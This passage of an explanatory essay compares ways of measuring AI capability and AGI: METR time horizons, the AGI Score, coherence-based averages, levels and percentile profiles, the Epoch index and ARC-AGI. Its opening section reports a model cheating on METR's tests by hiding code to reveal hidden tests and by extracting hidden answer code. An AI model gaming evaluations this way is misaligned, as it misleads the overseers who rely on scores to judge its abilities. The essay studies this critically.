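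The scoring rule is also a test condition, and it can matter more than the others. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

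METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model and the tasks were the same in all three calculations. An invented example shows how the scoring rule can make such a difference. Suppose a system makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the evaluators exclude the attempts that involved cheating. With b fixed at 1, these rates correspond to horizons of about 11, 64 and 32 hours, so doubling the success rate from 40% to 80% makes the horizon six times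 as long.

Counting cheating as failure shows how often the system did the work as instructed, but it may underestimate what the system can do, because a model that found a shortcut might also have managed without it. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a high score by any means, which is useful for security but is not the software skill that METR set out to measure. Leaving out cheating attempts relies on the remaining tasks being typical, and here it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

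METR's usual rule seems the best of the three for comparing a system with people, because the time a programmer takes to copy an answer doesn't show how long the task requires. Even so, METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. They depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, and METR believes that how it words its prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its task suite. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, so the 71-hour and 270-hour estimates extend the curve far beyond most of the data.

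METR still concluded, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR has since released new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,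 its staff judged none of the designs useful. People now score such tasks, so the results depend on the graders' standards and on whether they knew a model had written the designs.

### What a published score must state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting evaluations of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, a developer with a human baseline should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. The developer should also report how well the participants did, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the system's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and provide another point of comparison, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgments.

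These requirements would be useful for any comparison with people, but they mostly concern the human side. Readers also need to know the model's exact version, its harness and tools, how many times it attempted each task, and how much its results varied. They also need to know the scoring rule, how many attempts broke the rules, and what the score would be if the evaluators had counted those attempts differently.

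Describing the programming test result only as "human level" or "94th percentile" would leave out nearly all of this. A usable report would state that the system solved an average of 18 of 40 problems over six runs, give the range, and note that the system could run code but had no internet access. It would state that 1,000 adults with an upper secondary education took the test under the same conditions, that 100 of them could program, and how the evaluators found and paid the participants. It would give the system's percentile among all the adults (94th) and among the programmers (40th), with the sampling error for each. It would also state that the evaluators counted cheating as failure, and report how often it happened. Readers who preferred a different comparison group or scoring rule could then work out how much the result would change.

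## Combining results into a profile, a score or a level

A programming result covers only programming, however fully it is reported. An assessment of AGI produces dozens of such results, and assessors have to decide how to combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues turn them into a percentage, Morris and colleagues into a level, and Burnell and colleagues into a profile that keeps the abilities separate.

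### The AGI Score

The AGI Score is the sum of a system's points on ten abilities worth ten points each. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
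| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. The one-point difference is in working memory, where a summary table lists five points but the points for the separate tests add up to four.

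Twelve of the 30 points separating GPT-5 from GPT-4 come from processing images and sound. The graders treated GPT-4 as unable to do either, so GPT-5 gained four points for visual processing, six for auditory processing and two for working memory tests that involve images or a mix of senses. Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning account for another 13 points. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

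These three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacks. Extrapolating from the totals is therefore risky, because much of the remaining progress would have to come from abilities that had not improved. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out about two and a half years apart, reaches 100% around the start of 2029. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year, because developers still had to solve problems such as hallucination and continual learning.

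In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### How the total depends on the rule

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, and describe this as one of many reasonable choices. The weights within abilities are less equal. Speech recognition counts for four points and planning for one, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately.

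If memory storage counted for 20% of the total because so much other work depends on it, and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5 would score about 51%. That is 80% of the 63.3% it earned on those nine abilities (57 of 90 points). If evaluators instead left out speed because Burnell and colleagues consider it only partly cognitive, GPT-5 would score 54 out of 90, or 60%.

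A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores expressed as proportions, changes the result much more. GPT-5 has a zero among its ten scores, so its geometric mean is zero regardless of how well it does in mathematics.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Memory storage counts 20% | 24% | 51% |
| Speed left out | 27% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
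| Number of abilities with at least half marks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

A system with full marks for every ability would get the top result under all five rules, so the choice of rule doesn't affect what Hendrycks and colleagues would count as AGI. It does affect claims about partial progress. For example, GPT-5 is "more than halfway to AGI" under the first three rules but not under the other two.

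Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total "could be misleading", because a system could score 90% overall and zero for memory storage, a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the scores for the separate abilities along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. This seems to be an argument against adding the scores, since an extra point for musical judgment raises the AGI Score by the same amount whether or not the system can remember anything.

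### Penalizing uneven abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, and proposes a measure that limits this. It uses the generalized mean, a formula that includes several familiar averages as special cases:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, as proportions between 0 and 1, and p determines how much a strength can compensate for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. At −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

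A system with only two abilities, one at 100% and the other at 25%, would have an ordinary average of 62.5%, a geometric mean of 50%, a harmonic mean of 40% and a lowest score of 25%. A system with 62.5% for both abilities would score 62.5% under all four rules.

Fourati's coherence-based measure is the average of AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. The lowest score alone would be a poor measure of progress because it doesn't change when any other ability improves, and the ordinary average lets high scores make up for low ones too much. Using the first version's scores, Fourati obtains 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. For GPT-5, AGI_p falls from 58% at p = 1 to 50% at p = 0.5 and 16% at p = 0, and it is close to zero at p = −0.5 and below.

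GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, but the mean is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. Fourati does this partly because the formula can't handle zeros when p is negative. The results depend heavily on this floor, although Fourati describes it as small enough not to affect the scores. With a floor of one billionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 8%, and with a floor of 1% it would be about 39%. The 1% floor would also raise the coherence-based measure from 24% to about 36%.

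The tests can't show which floor is right, because the smallest credit a system can get for memory storage is one point out of ten, or 10%. A system with a millionth of human ability and one with 1% would both score zero.

For the same reason, one small success can greatly raise the score. If GPT-5 also passed the set-recall test, which uses a two-day-old list of words, its ordinary average would rise from 58% to 59%, but its coherence-based score would about double, from 24% to 49%. Fourati considers a larger improvement in memory storage, from zero to 30%, and finds a substantial gain, which works out to a score of about 55%. Fourati takes this as a sign that fixing one critical weakness can make a whole system much more capable. But passing set recall alone would produce most of that gain, so the score mainly reflects whether any ability is at zero.

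Fourati's case for penalizing imbalance rests partly on evidence about human abilities. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back reasoning and learning. Many engineered systems, too, can do no more than their weakest component allows. Whether this is true of an AI system depends on the job. Translating a letter requires no lasting memory, so a system without any can do it as well as one with perfect memory. Working for the same client for a year does require lasting memory, and excellent mathematics won't help much if it is missing. An ordinary average would therefore underrate the system without memory for the first job and overrate it for the second, and no single value of p would be right for both.

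Fourati also compares the results with outside benchmarks. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, close to its 7%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests are not on the same scale. Benchmark makers can raise or lower scores by choosing easier or harder items, and a comparison with GPT-5's results in grade-school mathematics would look very different. Fourati accepts that no single number can describe intelligence and recommends publishing the ordinary average alongside the stricter measures.

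### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues classify systems by performance and by generality. The table shows their thresholds and some of their examples, most of which date from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
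| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold | Not yet achieved |

Some narrow systems had already reached the highest level. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, and Morris and colleagues judged it better at this than the world's top scientists. They call a general system at the same level artificial superintelligence. Such a system might also do things that no person can do, such as communicate with animals.

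With levels, people who disagree about the definition of AGI can still use the same scale. Morris and colleagues think their "Competent" level fits many existing definitions, including Legg's, and that OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, is closer to "Exceptional". A system at the 60th percentile of skilled adults on nearly all cognitive tasks would then be an AGI in Legg's sense but not in OpenAI's, and both sides could agree on its level.

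This approach is modeled on the Levels of Driving Automation, a scale from 0 to 5 published by the engineering association SAE International. Morris and colleagues say its adoption made discussions of policy and progress on self-driving cars clearer. The driving levels describe how the driving is divided between the car and the person. Morris and colleagues rate this division of work separately from ability, on a scale that runs from "No AI" through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. For example, a hospital could use a system with "Expert" ability only as a consultant, for second opinions.

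The levels of AGI are defined less precisely than the levels of driving automation. Driving is one activity, and engineers can describe the roads and weather in which a car has to manage without help. A general AI system has to perform at its level on "most" cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed list of tasks and no stated share that counts as "most".

The rating depends heavily on what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose evaluators agree on 100 tasks, and a system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 60 of them, falls between the 50th and the 90th on another 30, and does no better than an unskilled person on the last 10. The system is an "Expert" AGI if "most" means more than half, "Competent" if it means at least 80%, and only "Emerging" if it means at least 95%. Morris and colleagues expect a very high share, which would tend to produce lower ratings.

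A level also hides a lot of progress. A system could improve from the 50th to the 89th percentile on every task and remain "Competent", then improve by one more percentile and become "Expert". A single level for a whole system also hides differences between tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues considered leading language models "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but "Emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They recommend that developers describe these differences in the documentation they publish with a model.

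"Levels of AGI" also distinguishes a system's potential from the performance its users get in practice. It rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because the system drew better than most people can. In practice, DALL-E 2 might have been only "Competent", because most users could not write instructions good enough to get such pictures.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also uses levels in its AI Capability Indicators, introduced in 2025. The indicators are nine five-level scales for abilities such as language, problem solving, vision and social interaction. Each level describes what systems at that level can do, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. Experts judge which description fits the best current systems. They placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

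A written description is easier for an official to use than a percentile. An education ministry can read what a level 4 system could do with language and consider what that would mean for schools. The OECD also doesn't need to test hundreds of people, as one would to find the 90th percentile of skilled adults. But the levels rely on expert judgment, and the step from level 2 to level 3 in vision may differ in size from the same step in language, so averaging the nine levels would make little sense. Unlike Morris and colleagues, the OECD includes physical abilities, with separate scales for handling objects and for robots.

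### Percentile profiles

Burnell and colleagues propose measuring what percentage of a sample of people a system outperforms on each of their ten faculties. They would show the ten results side by side, without calculating a total. Their paper illustrates this with three hypothetical systems and does not profile a real one.

In the ten-faculty framework, a system below the human median on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many such situations. The most demanding profile is at the 99th percentile on all ten.

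Few people are above the median on all ten faculties, even though half are above it on any one. If the faculties were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. But people's abilities are correlated, so someone who is above the median on reasoning is more likely to be above it on memory too. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.6, about the average for people's broad abilities, and scores followed a normal distribution, about 13% of people would be above the median on all ten.

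By the same calculation, about 13% of people would be below the median on all ten faculties. The remaining three quarters would be above it on some and below it on others. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system just above the median on all ten matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but only about one person in eight would score below the system on every faculty, and most people would still be better than it on at least one.

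The median criterion is therefore demanding for a system that is supposed to match people. About seven in eight adults would fail it, and all of them would fit Burnell and colleagues' description of the lowest kind of profile, which has "significant cognitive weaknesses". Under the same assumptions, about one person in 20,000 would meet the 99th-percentile criterion.

One could defend such criteria on the grounds that a person who is bad at navigation can choose a job that doesn't require it, whereas a company might use one AI system for millions of different jobs. A weakness in the system would then matter wherever somebody used it. But the criterion treats a system at the 49th percentile on one faculty the same as a system that can't do the tasks at all. The profile shows the difference, which is a good reason to publish it along with the category.

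Sampling error also makes it hard to tell whether a system meets the criterion. Suppose a system's true position is the 55th percentile on every faculty, and evaluators compare it with 300 randomly chosen people. On any one faculty, it has about a 96% chance of appearing above the sample median. If the errors on the ten faculties were independent, it would have only about a 66% chance of appearing above the median on all of them, as the criterion requires. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to state the uncertainty of every result, including uncertainty from poor tasks and from variation in the system's answers.

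A profile also requires combining results, because each faculty covers several abilities. For example, a system might recall facts better than almost anyone, fail to remember errands, and be average at recalling events. Its percentile for memory as a whole depends on how evaluators combine the three results. Burnell and colleagues suggest simply aggregating the results of the tasks within each faculty, or using a statistical method such as item response theory.

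### Item response theory

Item response theory is a way of estimating how able test-takers are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Psychologists developed it for tests in which people answer different questions, where the percentage of correct answers alone would be unfair to those who got the harder ones. A common version uses the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates more able test-takers from less able ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If a is 1 and ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73%. If a is 3, it is 95%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the answers.

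METR's time horizon uses a similar curve but measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people, whereas difficulty is estimated from the answers in item response theory.

The method can compare systems that took different tests, as long as other systems link the tests. Suppose model A scores 60% on an old test and model B scores 60% on a new one. Model C took both and scored 80% on the old test and 30% on the new one, which suggests that the new test is much harder. If each test is treated as a single large question with a discrimination of 1, the new test is about 2.2 units harder than the old one, so B is about 2.2 units more able than A. The formula predicts that B would score about 93% on the old test and A about 14% on the new one. Evaluators could check these predictions by giving each model the test it hasn't taken.

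### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this approach to combine many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index starts from whatever benchmark results are available, not from a list of abilities that a general intelligence must have. A model with good scores on hard benchmarks gets a high value even if nobody has run it on the easier ones.

When a new benchmark replaces a saturated one, scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable. If enough models have been tested on both, the index can put the scores on a common scale and track progress across the two tests. The comparison is weak when nearly all the scores on the new test are at the bottom. For example, every model except GPT-6 Astra scored zero on the Erdős conjectures, so those results alone would give little information about how much harder the set is than other tests.

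The table gives index values for several models that set a record when they came out, with the range that Epoch AI lists for each.

| Model | Release | Index | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
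| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

In September 2026, Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra listed the model's score as 167. The models of 2026 clearly score far above GPT-4 on these benchmarks, but the scores are less useful for ranking close competitors. Claude Fable 5 is less than one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and their ranges overlap almost completely, so their order could easily change as Epoch adds results.

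The scale has no natural zero. Adding 50 to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave all the predictions the same, so it makes no sense to say that Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, is 29% more capable than GPT-4, at 126.2. Differences between scores are meaningful, because if the statistical model is right, a gain of ten points anywhere on the scale multiplies a system's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor.

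No value on the index corresponds to AGI, because the calculation does not refer to what people can do. An ability that none of the benchmarks test has no effect on the result. For example, if the benchmarks do not test memory over several days, a model that gained this ability would not score higher for it, but the AGI Score would show the gain under memory storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues set weights by hand. Epoch doesn't have to, but its choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. If half of them tested mathematics, a model that improved only in mathematics would rise quickly in the index. Describing each model by a single number also assumes that one general ability accounts for most of the differences between models, which the studies by Krakauer and others support only in part. The index doesn't show when models have different strengths. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics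 but trails it in programming, so someone choosing a model for programming would do better to look at the programming results.

Epoch could place people on the same scale by having them take the benchmarks, but this would compare them with models only on the abilities the benchmarks cover. An adult with no training in advanced mathematics or programming might well score below GPT-4, and the score would not reflect the adult's ability to remember a week later what the questions were about.

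## ARC-AGI: a benchmark built on a theory of intelligence

François Chollet started with a definition of intelligence and wrote the ARC-AGI puzzles to fit it. Most benchmark makers start with a set of tasks, and the three frameworks start with principles or lists of abilities. Chollet designed the puzzles so that adults with no training in mathematics or programming could do well on them. Every puzzle is meant to be new to whoever attempts it, and solving it takes very little knowledge.

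### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, and can probably learn many other things. A chess program's skill doesn't support the same inference, because its developers may have built in the knowledge or supplied millions of practice games. With unlimited data, developers can train a system to almost any level of skill without making it better at handling anything new. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

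He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition has five terms:

- Scope is the range of tasks over which one measures the system.
- Skill is how well the system's finished solution to a task would score on average.
- Priors are the relevant information the system has before it starts learning the task.
- Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning, as long as that information is still new to it.
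- Generalization difficulty is how far the simplest solution to the practice examples would have to change to work in the test.

The formula has this shape:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ P(C) · GD / (P + E)]

Here ω is the value one places on a task and θ is the level of skill required. GD stands for generalization difficulty, P for priors and E for experience. C is one possible course of training, P(C) is its probability, and the sum covers only the courses in which the system reaches the required skill. A system that learns a task only some of the time therefore gets less credit.

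Chollet measures the last three terms by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and a system already contains 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. Someone who had the system and the shortest program that handles the practice examples would still have to write 300 bits to solve the task, so GD is 0.3. Now suppose two such systems reach the same skill. The first takes in 600 bits of relevant information, so its E is 0.6. The second takes in 1,400 bits because it has to see the same things several times, so its E is 1.4. GD/(P + E) is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, for the first system and 0.3/1.6, or about 0.19, for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task.

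Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet offers it as a guide for research and accepts that other definitions may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, includes doubt about whether efficient learning accounts for everything people mean by intelligence.

Of the six questions that a capability framework has to answer, Chollet is firmest about test conditions. He says people and machines should start with similar knowledge and get similar amounts of practice. He requires one ability, learning, and wants tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. He would compare a system with people over the tasks that a typical person can learn, but he doesn't define a sample. His formula combines the results as a weighted average, but evaluators have to choose the weights, and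 he doesn't say what score would count as AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop to run the benchmark, later set a threshold in its *ARC-AGI Series*, which defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

### A grid puzzle

ARC-AGI-1, released with the 2019 paper, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees about three pairs of input and output grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies it to a new input. The puzzle below is invented, but one in Chollet's paper has a similar rule. R is a red cell, B is a blue one, and each input is to the left of its output.

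```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test
. . . .   . . . .     . R . .   . . . .     . . . .   ? ? ? ?
R . . B   . . R B     . . . .   . . . .     . . . .   ? ? ? ?
. . . .   . . . .     . . . .   . R . .     B . . R   ? ? ? ?
. . . .   . . . .     . B . .   . B . .     . . . .   ? ? ? ?
```

In both demonstrations, the red cell moves toward the blue one and stops when they touch. In the test, red must move left, so the third row of the answer is `B R . .` and the other rows stay empty. The rule "move red right or down until it meets blue" also fits both demonstrations but fails the test. The solver must produce the whole grid, including its size, and a single wrong cell counts as failure.

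Solving this puzzle requires knowing that objects persist, move and touch. Chollet limits the puzzles to such "core knowledge", which some psychologists believe people have from birth or acquire very early. Core knowledge covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles contain no words and no learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled what belongs on this list.

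### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024, although developers scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold over that period. Scores then jumped when systems began to adapt during the test, either by searching through possible solutions or by training further on a puzzle's examples. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000.

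Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* why they had already begun to replace the test. Teams in the 2020 contest had between them solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute force, trying huge numbers of simple programs until one fit. Over the years, contestants had also received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, and each score revealed a little about the puzzles. The puzzles were also too easy to distinguish between able people, with two early testers scoring 97% and 98%.

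A recent result supports the worry about shortcuts. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, very small by current standards, trained from scratch on ARC data. Training and testing took just over four hours on one chip. Cognizant reported the score itself and used the public puzzles, which are generally easier than the private ones. Still, a model trained only on grid puzzles can't do other kinds of tasks, such as translating a letter, so a score of 76% is compatible with having almost no general ability. The same approach scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

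ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but combines several rules in one puzzle. In one example, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, enlarge some coloured objects and fit each into the hole that matches its shape. In another, the solver uses a key of coloured rectangles, giving each shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. ARC Prize (2025) announced that the new version had "the same relative ease for humans", but people took three to five minutes per puzzle (the foundation's papers differ), compared with about 30 seconds in the previous version.

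### What 100% and 60% mean

Reported human scores for ARC-AGI-2 range from 60% to 75%, although they come from the same study. ARC Prize paid 407 members of the public in San Diego to attempt candidate puzzles, with a $5 bonus for each one they solved. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives the average human score as 60%. Chollet and colleagues report that participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted across all candidate puzzles and 66% across the puzzles in the final sets. The figure is 75% when counted by puzzle.

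The 100% figure for ARC-AGI-2 means that, for each puzzle, at least two of the people who tried it (typically about nine or ten) solved it within two attempts. If a puzzle had several test grids, solving one was enough. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* points out that the 98% for ARC-AGI-1 was the score of one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. The ARC-AGI-2 figure doesn't require any one person to have scored close to 100%.

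ARC Prize also dropped candidate puzzles that fewer than two people solved. With ten testers, a puzzle that only one person in ten can solve has about a 26% chance of passing this filter, so some of the remaining puzzles may be too hard for most people. The human averages in the study ranged from 60% to 75%, so an AI system that scores 80% would beat all of them and still fall short of the "human score" of 100%.

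### The scores

The table lists notable scores on the two later versions. The contest winner's score comes from the fully private puzzles, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | NVARC, winner of the annual contest | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from Poetiq | 54% |
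| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Best systems | Above 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |

The first gains on ARC-AGI-2 came largely from trial and error. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best systems proposed a solution, checked it against the demonstrations and revised it until it fitted. Poetiq's version of this method cost about $30 per puzzle.

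The ARC Prize Foundation doubts that all the progress reflects better reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper, describes how a developer could have a model write new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, little in the test would still be new. The foundation believes this happened, whether or not developers intended it. It noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' usual colour code, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, though the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or any colours. This suggests the model was trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score.

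### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 short computer games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

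The designers took a test of novelty from Chollet's theory. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They also made the private games different from the public ones, so that practising on the public games would help less.

For the human baseline, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, with ten people trying each candidate game. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first encounter with it. Here too, "100% solvable by humans" describes the panel as a whole, since each person tried only about nine games in a session.

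Systems get credit for using few actions, which stand for the amount of experience they need. For each level that a system completes, the score is

(h / a)²

where h is the baseline number of human actions and a is the system's number. A system that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, not 50%. ARC Prize stops a system after five times the baseline, so a completed level is worth at least 4%. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, a system that finishes the first three as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores 40%. If it needed twice as many actions, it would score 10%. A total of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that a system won one game in 200.

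At launch, the human baseline was the second-best player of ten, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top AI score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize then switched to the median player on each level and allowed some extra credit for beating the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this raised scores for people and AI by about half a percentage point. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% and took first place. The new baseline still excludes players who did not complete the level.

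### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, its hidden reasoning also stays available between requests, and software condenses long histories (compaction). Each score below comes from the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for models that run on their companies' servers.

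| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is almost as large. Astra hardly needed the extra effort with the Provider Adapter. A plausible explanation for the gap is that Astra could work out most of the games either way but lost track of its conclusions when it had only its notes. People remember their reasoning between moves, so the Provider Adapter may be closer to the conditions human players had. With this harness, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions per level on average.

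ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare models because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. The closest available comparison for Astra's 99.9% is the 38.3% that OpenAI measured for Sol with retained reasoning and compaction.

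ARC Prize has become more willing to accept such features. In March it planned to publish official scores without any harness, because a harness built by researchers at Duke University had raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. In July, after OpenAI published Sol's higher score, Chollet distinguished harnesses built for the benchmark from general settings available to every customer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers the general settings fair if testers report them and their cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

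### What the scores are evidence for

The best argument for ARC-AGI is that it revealed failures that exams of expert knowledge had missed. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on it, while GPT-5.4 Pro could solve 38% of the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. Nobody would have expected from the mathematics results alone that these models would struggle with games that members of the public finish in about eight minutes. The results for Sol suggest that part of this failure came from a test set-up that discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and the squared score made the failure look worse. But Sol still scored only 38.3% with its reasoning retained, so the set-up doesn't fully explain the failure.

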